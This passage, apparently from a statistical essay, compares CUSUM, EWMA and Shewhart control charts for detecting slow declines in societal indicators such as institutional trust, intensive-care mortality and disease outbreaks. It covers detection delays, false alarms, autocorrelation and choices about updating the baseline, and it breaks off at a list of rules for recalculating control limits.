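The rule is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. For γ = 938 and a one-sigma step, it gives a delay of 13.7 readings, but the true figure is about 10. It also overstates how much halving the step lengthens the delay when the designer matches *k* to the step. If we set *k* to half of each step and keep 938 readings between false alarms, Siegmund's formula gives delays of about 10, 31 and 82 readings for steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 sigma, so each halving roughly triples the delay.

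Very small steps still take a long time to detect. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a rise of a tenth of a sigma, for which each reading provides a hundredth of the information it would provide for a one-sigma rise. They used a different procedure, which starts from a probability distribution for the date of the change, and it took about 500 readings to signal, or over 40 years of monthly data.

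### How much the optimality result is worth

Some statisticians think Lorden's criterion is too pessimistic, because it assumes the least favourable readings before the change. In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed an alternative that still assumes the worst date for the change but averages over the earlier readings. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential Change Detection Revisited*, replied that Pollak's version assumes the timing of the change does not depend on the readings so far, whereas Lorden's allows past events to trigger the change.

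Moustakides's point is a good one for institutions. A ministry might cut an inspection budget because recent results were good, and the decline would then begin right after a run of good readings. For a CUSUM, the dispute matters little in practice. With *h* = 4, the average delay after a one-sigma step is 8.38 readings if the chart has just started and 7.68 if it has been running for a long time, according to Knoth's manual.

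A more serious limitation is that the proofs assume a step of known size. If someone sets *k* for a one-sigma step but the actual step is half a sigma, the chart is no longer optimal. The best chart can also depend on the goal. Xie and colleagues report that a Shewhart chart gives the highest probability of signalling at the very reading where the change occurs.

### From readings to years

If trust dropped from 40% to 38.5% and stayed there, an annual CUSUM with *h* = 5 would signal about ten years later, but it would raise a false alarm only about once every 938 years. That is far rarer than any government needs, so a lower *h* makes more sense.

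The next table uses Siegmund's formula for a one-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and a one-sigma step. The last column is for a one-sided Shewhart chart whose limit gives the same interval between false alarms.

| *h* | Years between false alarms | CUSUM delay (years) | Shewhart delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.44 | 20 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 2.21 | 50 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 2.84 | 100 | 6.1 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 52 |

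If one false alarm in 20 years is tolerable, lowering *h* to about 1.44 cuts the delay from ten years to 3.4. But it also removes most of the CUSUM's advantage over a simple rule that signals whenever a reading falls 1.64 sigma below the baseline. That rule has the same false alarm rate and takes only about six months longer on average. The CUSUM's well-known advantage comes from comparisons in which false alarms are hundreds of readings apart, and people who watch annual data usually can't accept the detection delay that comes with so few false alarms.

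In 1960, Ewan and Kemp fixed the delay and the false alarm rate, then found the step that a one-sided CUSUM could be designed to detect. In their figures, which Knoth's manual reprints, a chart with 250 readings between false alarms can detect a step of 1.9 sigma in an average of three readings, or 1.1 sigma in an average of seven. Making false alarms four times rarer raises these steps to 2.2 and 1.3 sigma. For an annual indicator, a government that wants to detect a change within about three years should expect to catch only changes of around two sigma or more, unless it accepts far more false alarms.

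The other way to shorten the delay is to collect more information. Splitting the same 1,000 interviews a year into twelve monthly batches doesn't add any. Each batch has about 83 people and a sigma of 5.4 points, so a drop of 1.5 points is only 0.28 sigma, and each month provides a twelfth of the information in the annual survey. The chart may still signal a few months earlier because nobody has to wait for the end of the year.

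Interviewing 1,000 people every month keeps sigma at 1.5 points and cuts the delay for a CUSUM with *h* = 5 from ten years to ten months, with a false alarm about every 78 years. But it costs twelve times as much. A cheaper option is to interview 4,000 people once a year, which halves sigma and makes the same drop a step of nearly two sigma. The delay with *h* = 5 is then about four years. These calculations assume that all the variation is sampling error. If opinion itself moves up and down from year to year, larger samples help less.

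### Slow drift

All the figures so far are for a step change. A slow decline looks more like a linear drift, in which the mean moves by a constant amount each period. The CUSUM has a much smaller advantage in detecting a drift than a step change.

Suppose the mean rises by 0.1 sigma per reading and there is no noise. For the first five readings the mean is no higher than the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM stays at zero. The next readings add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. The sum reaches 4.5 at reading 14 and 5.5 at reading 15, when a chart with *h* = 5 signals.

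The mean won't reach the three-sigma limit of a one-sided Shewhart chart until reading 30, so any earlier signal depends on noise. The probability of a signal at reading *t* is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3 − 0.1*t*, which is 0.2% at the first reading, 2.3% at the tenth and 13.6% at the nineteenth. The probability of no signal so far is the product of the probabilities of no signal at each reading, and it falls below one half at reading 19. The Shewhart chart therefore takes about a quarter longer than the CUSUM to detect this drift, but about four times as long to detect a one-sigma step.

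Comparing a noise-free CUSUM with the median of a noisy Shewhart chart is crude, but published results support the conclusion. Knoth's manual reprints run lengths that Aerne, Champ and Rigdon calculated in 1991 for charts with 465 readings between false alarms:

| Drift per reading (sigma) | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limits at 3.069 | 96.0 | 44.2 | 19.1 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
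| EWMA, λ = 0.133 | 54.2 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

At a drift of 0.1 sigma per reading, the EWMA chart signals six readings sooner than the Shewhart chart. Its advantage grows for slower drifts, but the Shewhart chart takes less than twice as long at every drift rate studied, down to about 0.006 sigma per reading. Adding a rule that signals when four out of five readings lie well to the same side of the center line cuts the Shewhart chart's detection time at a drift of 0.1 sigma from 19.1 to 15.5 readings, with the limits widened to keep false alarms equally rare.

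The manual also gives CUSUM figures from a 2009 paper by Zou, Liu and Wang. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.62, a one-sided CUSUM takes 14.7 readings to detect a drift of 0.1, close to the noise-free estimate. Changing *k* makes little difference at that drift. Charts with *k* = 0.25 and *k* = 0.75 and the same false alarm rate take 15.4 and 14.2 readings. At a drift of 0.01, the smaller *k* does better, taking 57 readings against 69.

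CUSUM and EWMA charts have a smaller speed advantage over a Shewhart chart for a drift than for a small step, because a drift keeps growing. If the mean drifts by 0.1 sigma per reading, it has moved by two sigma after 20 readings, and a Shewhart chart detects changes of that size quite well. After a single step of half a sigma, the mean moves no further, so detection by a Shewhart chart still depends on an unusually extreme reading.

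For the trust survey in the first section, a fall of half a point a year is a third of a sigma a year, so the column for 0.32 is close enough to use. An EWMA would signal after a little under seven years and a Shewhart chart after about eight, when trust had fallen to roughly 36 or 37%. Trust would take 20 years to reach the government's fixed trigger of 30%. Most of the benefit here comes from basing the limits on ordinary variation, which saves about 12 years. Using an EWMA instead of a Shewhart chart saves about one more.

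### How the delay depends on the speed of the drift

Lorden's rule has a counterpart for changes that keep growing. The shortest achievable delay is about the time it takes for the information from the readings after the change to add up to log γ. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) proves that, when false alarms are very rare, no procedure can be much faster than this, and that a modified CUSUM designed for the expected pattern of growth achieves it.

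For a drift of *d* sigma per reading, the *n*th reading contributes *n*²*d*²/2, and the total after *n* readings is roughly *n*³*d*²/6. Setting this equal to log γ gives

delay ≈ (6 log γ / *d*²)^(1/3)

With *d* = 0.1 and γ = 465, the predicted delay is about 15 readings. This is a little high, as with the rule for steps, since the EWMA takes 13. Halving the speed of the drift should lengthen the delay by about 60%, whereas halving the size of a step quadruples it. A drift ten times slower should take 4.6 times as long to detect. In the table, slowing the drift from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the delay 4.1 times as long for the EWMA and 5.0 times as long for the Shewhart chart.

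A slower drift takes longer to detect, but the delay grows less than in proportion, so the indicator has declined less by the time the chart signals. At a drift of 0.1 sigma per reading, the mean has moved about 1.3 sigma when the EWMA signals, compared with 0.54 sigma at a drift of 0.01. However, the slower drift takes 54 readings to detect, which is half a century for an annual survey, so the result is more useful for monthly or weekly data.

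A decline that gradually reverses is harder to detect, as when a scandal damages trust and the effect then fades. Liang and colleagues can guarantee good performance only if the information in each new reading shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of readings since the change. If it shrinks faster, the chart may never accumulate enough evidence to signal.

### Most false alarms come before the average

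If a chart averages 20 years between false alarms, most of the waits are shorter than 20 years, because a few very long ones raise the average. On a Shewhart chart, the chance of a false alarm is the same at every reading, so the first false alarm is more likely to come at the first reading than at any other.

When false alarms are rare, the probability of getting through *n* readings without one is about e^(−*n*/ARL), where ARL is the average number of readings until the first false alarm. The chance of reaching the ARL without a false alarm is therefore about e^(−1), or 37%. About 63% of first false alarms come before the ARL, and half come within the first 0.69 × ARL readings.

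CUSUMs follow nearly the same pattern, except that a sum starting from zero needs a few readings to reach the limit. For *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 3, Knoth's manual reproduces a mean of 117.4 readings before a false alarm and a median of 82. About one chart in twenty raises a false alarm by reading 9, and the same share have raised none after 345. An annual chart that averages one false alarm every 20 years has roughly a 40% chance of raising one in its first decade. An agency that launches such a chart should tell people this beforehand, because an early false alarm could otherwise discredit the monitoring.

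The ARL also doesn't give the probability that a particular signal is real, which depends on how often real declines occur. If a decline begins about every 50 years and the chart averages 20 years between false alarms, the false alarm comes first with probability (1/20)/(1/20 + 1/50), or 71%, so about seven signals in ten would be false. Raising *h* from 1.44 to 2.84 makes false alarms five times rarer and cuts that share to a third, but it also lengthens the detection delay from about three and a half years to about six.

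### False alarms across many indicators

A monitoring office would probably watch more than one indicator. Suppose it runs 50 monthly CUSUMs on independent indicators, each with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. Each chart would raise a false alarm every 465 months on average, or about every 39 years. Together, the 50 charts would raise an average of 50/465 = 0.108 false alarms a month, or about one every nine months.

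At that rate, the office could easily start ignoring its charts, especially if real declines are rare. It could also make the opposite mistake and find a convincing explanation for why the one indicator that signalled fell, even though a signal somewhere among 50 charts is weak evidence that anything has changed.

Raising the limit *h* on each chart fixes this problem with fairly little added delay, because the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. To get back to one false alarm in 465 months across the whole set, each chart must average 23,250 months between false alarms. Siegmund's formula gives an *h* of about 8.9 for this. The delay after a one-sigma step then rises from 10 months to about 18, while false alarms fall fiftyfold. Health services that screen thousands of doctors at once need even higher limits.

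The calculation changes if the indicators are not independent. Fifty questions from the same survey share the same respondents, so one unusual sample can set off several charts together. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in clusters with longer quiet periods in between, and a cluster is much easier to mistake for a real crisis than a single false alarm. The office would have to check whether simultaneous signals come from separate data before treating them as confirmation of one another.

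Adding a Shewhart chart to the CUSUM to catch a sudden collapse creates a similar but smaller problem with false alarms. If the Shewhart chart alone averages 370 readings between false alarms and the CUSUM alone averages 465, the two together would average only a little over 200. Widening the Shewhart limits to 3.5 sigma removes most of the extra alarms and still catches a very large drop quickly.

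## Which assumptions do societal data break?

The run lengths in the last section depend on independent readings, a stable and exactly known baseline, and an indicator whose definition doesn't change. When societal data break these assumptions, the charts usually give more false alarms, and most remedies reduce false alarms but also delay the detection of real declines.

The calculations below use Siegmund's formula for a one-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. When every assumption holds, this chart averages 938 readings between false alarms and takes an average of 10.3 readings to detect a one-sigma step.

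### Neighbouring readings resemble each other

Trust in an institution this year depends partly on trust last year, because most people keep most of their opinions. Statisticians call this resemblance between neighbouring readings autocorrelation. In the simplest model, each reading's deviation from the mean is a fraction φ of the previous deviation plus independent noise. If φ is 0.5, readings one year apart have a correlation of 0.5, readings two years apart 0.25, and so on.

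A CUSUM adds readings up, so its false alarms depend on how much a sum of readings varies. For *n* independent readings with a variance of 1, the sum has a variance of *n*. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, the variance over a long stretch is about

*n* × [1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …)] = 3*n*

The long-run variance triples, so sums drift √3, or 1.73, times as far as the chart's designer expected. A rough way to allow for this is to divide both *k* and *h* by 1.73 before using Siegmund's formula. The average time between false alarms then falls from 938 readings to about 40, so a monthly chart would raise a false alarm every three or four years instead of every 78.

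The simplest remedy is to raise the limit. By the same rough method, an *h* of about 13 brings the interval between false alarms back to 938 readings, but the delay in detecting a one-sigma step grows from 10 readings to about 25.

Zwetsloot and colleagues say the usual practice is instead to fit a time-series model to the baseline data and chart the residuals, which are the differences between each reading and the model's forecast of it. If the model is right, the residuals are independent and ordinary limits apply. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise fitting the model to the first part of the baseline and using the rest to set the limits, which is hard with twenty yearly readings.

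Residuals can also understate a real change. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the mean drops by one sigma. The first reading after the drop falls, on average, a full sigma below the forecast. But each later forecast includes half of the drop, so later residuals average only half a sigma below zero. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.87 sigma, so a one-sigma step in the readings becomes a step of 0.58 standard deviations on the residual chart. A CUSUM with the usual settings takes about 28 readings to detect it. Setting *k* for the smaller step cuts this to about 25, the same as with the higher limit. The two remedies perform equally because three correlated readings carry about as much information about the mean as one independent reading, and no chart can recover the lost information. With φ at 0.9, later residuals shift by only a tenth of the step.

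*The CHEWMA Chart* (Díaz-Arellano and Zarzo, 2025) reviews control charts outside industry and finds autocorrelated data in fields from health care to wastewater treatment and finance. Besides residual charts, it lists models that build the correlation into the chart, and limits that the analyst adjusts by trial until an acceptable share of readings falls outside them. The last method needs no model, but it needs a long history without real changes.

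### Intensive-care deaths in Australia and New Zealand

Moran and Solomon (2013), in *Statistical process control of mortality series*, examined how common these problems are in monthly death rates from 137 intensive-care units between 1995 and 2009, using 491,324 patient records. Of the 71 units with enough unbroken data to check, 25 had clear autocorrelation. All 36 units with at least six years of continuous data had a marked seasonal pattern, and mortality was clearly falling in 30 of them.

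Moran and Solomon then studied one unit closely, first charting its death rate against limits based on the rate expected given how ill the patients were. The charts signalled often, and with fixed EWMA limits most of the signals came in the early years. Next they subtracted a straight-line trend from the data and fitted a model that allowed for seasons, autocorrelation and changes in volatility. The model's residuals stayed inside their limits, and they concluded that the earlier signals were false positives.

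That conclusion is reasonable for signals due to seasons or autocorrelation, but doubtful for the trend. Mortality in this unit fell over the 15 years, so the early signals may well reflect death rates that really were higher than the later average. Subtracting the trend removes that difference. If mortality had risen slowly for 15 years instead, subtracting the trend could have left a chart with just as few signals. Moran and Solomon also fitted the model to the same data, so it is not surprising that the residuals looked well behaved.

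The same weakness affects a popular shortcut, which uses the previous EWMA as the forecast and draws the control limits around it, so that the centre line follows the data. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of chart and count it as an advantage that it stays in control while a process changes slowly and steadily. This may suit a machine that warms up during the day, but someone watching for slow decline needs the chart to signal such a change.

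If an indicator with independent readings falls by 0.1 sigma a year and λ = 0.2, the moving centre line settles half a sigma above the true mean. With three-sigma limits, the chance of a low signal then stays at about 0.6% a year, so the average wait for one is roughly 170 years. An EWMA chart with a fixed baseline detects the same drift in about 13 years.

### The baseline is an estimate

An analyst who averages 20 independent yearly readings gets a baseline mean with a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22 sigma. An error of that size has a large effect on a CUSUM, because the chart adds it in again at every reading. For a chart that watches for a fall, the results are:

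| Estimated baseline mean | Readings between false alarms | Delay after a one-sigma fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 sigma too high | 170 | 7.6 |
| exact | 938 | 10.3 |
| 0.22 sigma too low | about 7,200 | 16 |

The chance of an error at least this large in the unlucky direction is about one in six. Nobody can tell from the chart that such an error has occurred, so two agencies with the same design and equally long records could have very different false alarm rates.

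The analyst also has to estimate sigma, and an estimate from 20 readings is typically off by about 16%. If sigma is set 16% too low, the average run between false alarms falls from 938 readings to about 240, even when the mean is exact. With the error in the mean as well, it falls to fewer than 70. Autocorrelation also makes the baseline less reliable, since a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings raises the standard error of the mean from 0.22 sigma to nearly 0.4 sigma.

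More data would solve the problem, but Zwetsloot and colleagues call the amounts required "impractically large". The CUSUM here would need about 1,400 baseline readings to keep an error of one standard error in the unfavorable direction from cutting the time between false alarms by more than a fifth. The alternative is again to raise the limit. An *h* of 7.9 keeps false alarms at least 938 readings apart even if the estimated mean is 0.22 sigma too high, but if the estimate is correct, the chart takes 16 readings instead of 10 to detect a one-sigma fall.

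Self-starting charts don't need a separate baseline period. They compare each new reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier readings, starting after the first few. A standard formula converts the difference into a value that follows a normal distribution if nothing has changed, and this value goes into a CUSUM or EWMA. If the chart doesn't signal, the reading is added to the baseline. An agency could therefore begin monitoring a new indicator in the indicator's fourth or fifth year instead of its twentieth.

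The method depends on assumptions about the readings that can be impossible to verify, as Zwetsloot and colleagues point out, and its performance depends heavily on the first few values. It is also poorly suited to slow change, because the baseline gradually absorbs the lower readings. If the mean falls by one sigma after 20 readings, the expected gap between a new reading and the baseline shrinks to two-thirds of a sigma by the eleventh reading after the fall. If the indicator was already falling by 0.1 sigma a year when monitoring began, after 20 years it has dropped by two sigma, but the latest reading is only about one sigma below the average of the earlier ones. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a recommendation to add an ordinary study of past data once enough readings have built up, which might reveal such a decline.

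### The indicator may have no stable mean

A longer baseline helps only if there is a fixed mean to estimate. Some indicators follow a random walk, in which each year's value is last year's value plus a random step, with no tendency to return to any particular level. If the steps have a standard deviation of one point, the indicator will typically be about four points from its starting value after 16 years and eight points after 64. A chart with a fixed baseline will eventually signal, correctly indicating that the level has moved. But the indicator was never "in control", and the alarm gives no reason to look for a particular cause or to expect a further fall.

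When an indicator already has a trend, the analyst can chart deviations from the trend line, but the chart then tests only whether the trend has changed. If trust fell by half a point a year throughout the baseline, a continued fall at that rate counts as normal.

To check whether an indicator wanders, an analyst would plot it and then usually run a unit-root test. The basic version, the Dickey–Fuller test, estimates φ from the data. A φ below 1 means that the indicator tends to return to its mean after a disturbance, while a φ of exactly 1 means that it wanders. The test assumes that φ is 1 and rejects this only if the estimate is far enough below 1. Moran and Solomon applied two versions of the test to 15 years of monthly data from their example unit. Both rejected wandering, but in favor of a return to a falling trend rather than to a fixed mean.

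Thirty yearly readings are often too few to show whether an indicator wanders or has a stable mean. Suppose the true φ is 0.8, so that half of any disturbance fades in about three years. The estimate of φ has a standard error of roughly √((1 − 0.8²)/30), or 0.11, which puts the true value less than two standard errors below 1. To reject wandering, the test requires an estimate about three standard errors below 1, because estimates of φ from short series tend to be too low even when the indicator wanders. The test will therefore usually fail to reject wandering even though the indicator has a stable mean, so that failure isn't evidence of wandering.

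Monthly readings over the same 30 years don't make it easier to tell φ from 1. A yearly φ of 0.8 corresponds to a monthly φ of 0.98. The standard error shrinks to 0.01, but the gap below 1 shrinks to 0.018, so their ratio stays the same. Only a longer span of years would help, but the institution itself may have changed over that time. A percentage has to stay between 0 and 100, but it can wander a long way within those limits in 30 years.

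One response is to set the centre line at a target instead of estimating it from data. Díaz-Arellano and Zarzo note that researchers outside industry rarely have a period when the process was known to be under control, and that one author in environmental management proposed setting the centre line at whatever level people judge adequate. This makes sense for an indicator that may have no natural mean. But measuring departure from a target makes the chart more like a threshold on the indicator's level, and its calculated false alarm rate no longer means much.

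Assuming a single date of change is also often unrealistic. Cooper and Meyn (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, give the example of a car engine that gets noisy, gradually loses power and seizes up an hour later. If the change is defined as the moment the engine seizes, standard theory counts an alarm ten minutes earlier as false, even though it is useful. Cooper and Meyn instead penalise an early alarm in proportion to how early it is, and they still use a CUSUM. An institution that loses trust for years before a crisis resembles this engine more than the abrupt change that standard theory assumes.

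### Changes in definition and coding

If an office changes how it counts something, the indicator can jump even though the thing being counted hasn't changed. A chart can't distinguish such a jump from a real one, and it may not signal a small jump until years later, when few people remember that the counting rules changed.

Hamm, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Control charts for chronic disease surveillance*, studied this with records of juvenile diabetes in the Canadian province of Manitoba, where diagnosis codes changed in April 1979 and hospital codes changed again in April 2004. They applied 18 published rules for identifying a case, such as one hospital stay or two visits to a doctor within two years, to the same records, and dropped a few that gave too many very small counts. For each remaining rule, they fitted a smooth curve to the yearly number of cases and checked which of the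 42 years from 1975 to 2016 fell outside limits around it. Their charts compared observed with expected counts and were not CUSUMs or EWMAs.

For new cases of diabetes in children, between 57% and 76% of years were out of control with limits of 0.8 standard deviations, depending on the rule. Limits this narrow would exclude about 42% of normally distributed readings by chance. Limits of two standard deviations would exclude only about 5% by chance, but between 19% and 33% of years were still out of control. For the total number of children with diabetes, the share of years out of control ranged from 7% to 52%.

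For new cases, all 15 rules flagged 1980 under the narrow limits, and 14 did under the wide ones. Hamm and colleagues attribute the signals in 1980 and 1981 to the coding switch in 1979, which is plausible, but they didn't test it against clinical records. Every rule also flagged 2000 for new cases and 1997 for total cases, though the coding didn't change in either year. The charts could show which years needed an explanation, but explaining them would take someone who knew how clinics had filled in their forms.

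Even within one coding system, the measured rate of new cases depended on the choice of rule. In the late 1970s, it averaged about 13 per 100,000 a year under the strictest rules and 262 under the loosest.

The best remedy is to run the old and new definitions side by side for a while and subtract the difference between them. This costs money, and someone has to plan it before the switch. Without that overlap, the analyst can start a new baseline after each break, but this can leave little time for monitoring. In Manitoba, a 20-year baseline starting in 1980 would have ended in 1999, only about four years before the next new code. Survey firms cause the same kind of break when they move from telephone to web interviews.

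### Seasons and outbreaks

Switching from yearly totals to monthly or weekly data for faster detection introduces seasonal variation. Suppose an indicator rises one sigma above its mean at the peak of each year and falls one sigma below it at the trough. On a weekly chart, the high season adds about 5.7 to a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5, enough to pass a limit of 5 nearly every year. On a monthly chart, it adds only about 1.3. The usual remedy is to subtract the baseline average for each calendar month, but five years of data contain only five Januaries, so the January average has a standard error of 0.45 sigma.

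Counts of disease cases also tend to vary more than the standard model, the Poisson distribution, allows. In that model, the variance equals the mean. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) studied daily reports of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia from 1991 to 2004. The mean was 1.53 cases a day and the variance 13.76, so a three-sigma limit based on the Poisson model would have been only about one actual standard deviation above the mean. Most of the extra variation came from outbreaks, however. Outside them, the mean was 0.26 and the variance 0.31.

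Two experienced epidemiologists looked back over the data and identified 15 outbreaks. Watkins and colleagues then tested a CUSUM based on the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. They compared it with three widely used algorithms, C1 to C3, that measure each day against a baseline of seven recent days. The CUSUM also used a recent baseline, of between 7 and 56 days, so it could follow seasonal changes without a seasonal model. A two-day gap between the baseline and the current day kept the start of an outbreak from immediately raising the baseline. Watkins and colleagues set every method to about the same false alarm rate.

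| Method | Outbreaks detected, one false alarm in about 200 days | Outbreaks detected, one in about 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| C3, the best of the three algorithms | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| CUSUM, 7-day baseline | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| CUSUM, 28-day baseline | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| CUSUM, 56-day baseline | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The CUSUM missed far fewer outbreaks, and it did best with a baseline of intermediate length. At the higher false alarm rate, however, C3 detected more outbreaks on their first day, six compared with four for the 28-day CUSUM.

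Fifteen outbreaks is a small sample. The epidemiologists also identified them from the same case counts that the algorithms used, so the test measures agreement with expert judgement more than it measures accuracy. The outbreaks were large and stood out from a quiet background. A baseline of recent weeks works well for that kind of change, but it would adapt to a decline that took years.

### Detectable changes and important ones

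With large enough samples, a chart can detect changes that are too small to matter. A trust survey of 100,000 people would have a sigma of about 0.15 percentage points, and a CUSUM would signal a lasting drop from 40% to 39.85% after about ten surveys.

One way to prevent this is to use an indifference region, an idea that goes back to the 1950s. The designer chooses two sizes of change: changes up to the smaller one are acceptable, and changes beyond the larger one need quick detection. In between, it doesn't much matter whether the chart signals. *Optimized control charts using indifference regions* shows how to build this into a CUSUM. The designer sets the allowance *k* halfway between the two sizes, then sets *h* so that alarms are suitably rare when the mean has moved by the smaller amount.

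For the survey of 1,000 people, whose sigma is 1.5 points, a government might tolerate a lasting drop of 1.5 points but want to detect one of 4.5 points quickly. These drops are one and three sigma, so *k* is halfway between them, at 2. To keep alarms 100 years apart when the drop is 1.5 points, *h* should be about 1.5. The chart then takes about two years to detect a drop of 4.5 points. A Shewhart chart that meets the same requirement takes 2.7 years, so the CUSUM's advantage is again small for yearly data.

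The same paper includes one simulated example, built to suit its method, of 200 readings with two temporary shifts of one sigma and a lasting shift of three sigma near the end. The standard CUSUM and EWMA signalled at the temporary shifts. The adapted versions did not, and signalled as soon as the lasting shift began. In the paper's broader calculations, the adapted CUSUM was usually a little faster than the adapted EWMA, but the EWMA was less affected by an uncertain baseline. When the acceptable zone extends to two sigma, the paper recommends around 500 baseline readings.

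An indifference region also partly protects against the other problems in this section. With the settings above and a baseline error of 0.22 sigma, false alarms would still be well over a thousand years apart if trust hadn't changed, and a small jump from a new question wording probably wouldn't set off an alarm. But the chart detects gradual decline more slowly. If trust fell by half a point a year, it would signal after about nine years, ignoring noise, compared with a little under seven for the EWMA in the last section. A permanent loss of one point would set off an alarm only about once in 300 years.

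## Should the baseline stay fixed or be updated?

A societal chart has to run for decades, and an analyst will eventually want to recalculate its baseline because conditions have changed. A common method is to compare each new reading with the average of the last few years. With this moving baseline, a slow decline can continue indefinitely without causing a signal.

### A rolling baseline can hide a steady decline

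Suppose the baseline is the average of the previous *m* readings, and the indicator falls by *d* sigma a year. The readings in that average are between 1 and *m* years old, so their average age is (*m* + 1)/2 years. The newest reading therefore lies below the baseline by an average of

gap = *d*(*m* + 1)/2

The gap widens for the first *m* years of the decline and then stays the same, however long the decline lasts.

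With *d* = 0.1 and *m* = 5, the gap settles at 0.3 sigma. The sum in a CUSUM for detecting a fall, with *k* = 0.5, then decreases by 0.2 per reading on average, so the chart can signal only after a chance run of low readings. With *h* = 5, a rough calculation puts the average wait at hundreds of years. The same CUSUM would signal after about 15 years against a fixed baseline.

A longer baseline window helps the CUSUM detect slower declines. For each window length, the table shows the fastest decline that leaves the CUSUM with no upward drift, both in sigma and in percentage points for the trust survey, where sigma is 1.5 points.

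| Years in the rolling baseline | Gap when *d* = 0.1 (sigma) | Fastest hidden decline (sigma a year) | Same, in trust points a year | Loss over 50 years (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 1.55 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 2.4 |

If trust fell by 0.2 points a year, it would drop from 40% to 30% in fifty years without ever being more than about 0.6 points below the average of the previous five years. Even the government's crude 30% threshold would work better than a baseline updated this way, because trust would eventually reach it.

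A rolling baseline can hide a sudden drop too. After a lasting fall of one sigma, the average gap between each year's value and a five-year baseline is 1 sigma in the first year, then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and zero. With an allowance of 0.5 sigma, the CUSUM gains 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, peaks at about 0.9 and then falls back. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) proves a similar result for directional data, where a CUSUM with a continually updated mean eventually looks normal again after a real change. It warns users to act as soon as they diagnose a change.

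Monitoring software has the same weakness. *MOSS* (2026) describes a system that monitors the quality of search and recommendation results, with a separate check for "slow erosion" that compares the average score over the last 7 days with the average over the last 30. The midpoints of those two periods are about 11.5 days apart, so a steady decline of one point a month produces a gap of about 0.4 points between the averages. The check warns only when the gap reaches a full point, so it would miss this decline. That may be acceptable for a product that engineers revise every few weeks, but it would be a poor model for an indicator that people want to follow for a generation.

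Watkins and colleagues left the last two days out of their baseline. Leaving out the most recent years in the same way widens the gap by *d* for each year omitted. If the baseline is the five readings that ended ten years ago, the gap for *d* = 0.1 grows from 0.3 to 1.3 sigma, which a CUSUM can detect. But the gap still reflects only about the last 13 years of decline.

### Removing the trend can hide it completely

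On a chart of deviations from a trend line, a decline at the historical rate looks normal, however fast it is. Detrending hides more than a rolling average in this respect, because a faster decline at least leaves a larger gap between the readings and the rolling average. An analyst who refits the line every year may also miss a gradual acceleration, since each refit moves the line towards the new readings.

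Modelling autocorrelation can unintentionally remove part of a trend. Burger, in *On trend detection*, describes this as a known side effect of removing autocorrelation from a series before testing for a trend. Subtracting a fraction φ of the previous deviation shrinks a decline of *d* a year to (1 − φ)*d*, just as it shrinks a step. A trend also makes neighbouring readings resemble each other, so it can be mistaken for autocorrelation. Thirty independent readings scattered around a line that falls by 0.1 sigma a year have a correlation between neighbours of about 0.4. Modelling only that correlation would remove about 40% of the decline.

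Removing a trend makes sense when its cause is known and is not what the chart is meant to detect. For instance, the death rate in an ageing population may rise even if the quality of care has not declined.

### Why not keep the first baseline for ever?

A fixed baseline also hides some declines. *Making data count* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2019) illustrates this with a dice game in which each score represents a number of successful patient outcomes. The first 15 scores are ordinary rolls of a die, averaging about 3.5. The next 12 have 20 added to represent a better treatment, and the last three fall to between 14 and 16. Against the original limits, those last three still look like a great improvement. Only someone who recalculates the limits after the new treatment can see that about a third of the successes have disappeared. Similarly, if trust rose from 40% to 50% and then slid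 back to 42%, a chart with a baseline of 40% would give no sign of a fall.

The population can change as well. *CGR-CUSUM*, which presents a chart for hospital outcomes, advises recalculating the limits after any major change in patients' risk factors. Zwetsloot and colleagues give the example of a system that monitors escalator vibrations. The operator installs new machines, revises its maintenance policy and has to follow new safety laws, while the existing machines wear out. If investigators keep finding only ordinary variation when they look into signals, the baseline may no longer be valid, and leaving it unchanged would lead users to ignore the chart.

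Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend checking the baseline regularly, but acknowledge that nobody has settled how often. They suggest using recent readings that did not cause a signal, and leaving the limits alone if the difference is too small to matter in practice. This is sensible for a machine, but a slow decline produces years of readings without a signal, and each year's difference may be too small to matter. An analyst who followed the advice at every review could gradually absorb the decline into the baseline.

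The main argument for a fixed baseline is that it shows the total loss. A chart that is reset to each new level shows only the change since the last reset. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends that teams working on an improvement freeze the baseline and extend it forward as a stable reference for later results. It advises recalculating the baseline only when enough data show that the process has fundamentally changed.

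A reasonable rule is to update the baseline when the measurement or the population has changed in a way that would move the indicator even if the condition it tracks had stayed the same. If the condition itself has worsened, the old baseline is still the right comparison. These cases can be hard to tell apart. When older, more trusting people die and younger, less trusting people replace them, the population has changed, but that change may be the decline that a survey of trust is supposed to measure.

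### Published rules for recalculating limits

Donald Wheeler, in *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?* (1996), passes on four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical:

1. Do the data behave distinctly differently from before?
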